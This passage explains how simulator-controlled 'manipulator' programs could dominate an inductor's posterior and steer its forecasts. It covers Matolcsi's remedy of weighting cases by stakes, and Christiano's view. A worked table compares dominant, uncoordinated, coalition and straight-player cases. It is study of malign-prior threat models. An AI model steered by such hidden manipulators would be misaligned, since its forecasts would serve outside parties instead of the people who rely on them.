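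Matolcsi's remedy is to weight each case by how much depends on it, which works regardless of how many simulators compete. If the real decision matters a billion times more than a simulated one, and the inductor is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation, the real case still accounts for 99.9999% of what is at stake. In the discussion of Xu's post, Christiano likewise thought malign hypotheses could dominate what he expected to experience without dominating what he considered morally valuable.

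Simulators could respond by making their simulations much larger, or by offering rewards outside them. Matolcsi would regard this as a fair deal. If several simulators wanted opposite decisions, they might have to outbid one another, and the owners would benefit as long as they could trust the offers.

### Four possible posteriors

The table compares four illustrative posteriors. In each, the intended program has a weight of 0.1 and foreign programs have a total weight of 0.9. Manipulators predict 0 if they want a low forecast and 1 if they want a high one. In the dominant case, one manipulator with a weight of 0.8 wants a low forecast, and its opponents have a weight of 0.1. In the uncoordinated case, 100 equal manipulators choose at random whether to aim for a low or high forecast. In the coalition case, they all agree on a low one. In the last case, straight players have a weight of 0.85,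 and manipulators that want a low forecast have 0.05.

If the intended program forecasts 90%, the inductor's forecast is 19% with a dominant manipulator, about 54% with uncoordinated ones, 9% with a coalition and 85.5% with mostly straight players. These departures from 90% are errors if the data come from the world that the intended program describes, but some may be accurate if the data come from a simulation.

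| Case | Foreign share | Gross push if the intended forecast is 0.5 | Net push if the intended forecast is 0.5 | Gross push if the intended forecast is 0.9 | Net push if the intended forecast is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant manipulator | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.73 | −0.71 |
| Many uncoordinated manipulators | 0.90 | 0.45 | typically 0.045 either way | about 0.45 | about −0.36 |
| A coalition | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
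| Mostly straight players | 0.90 | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.045 | −0.045 |
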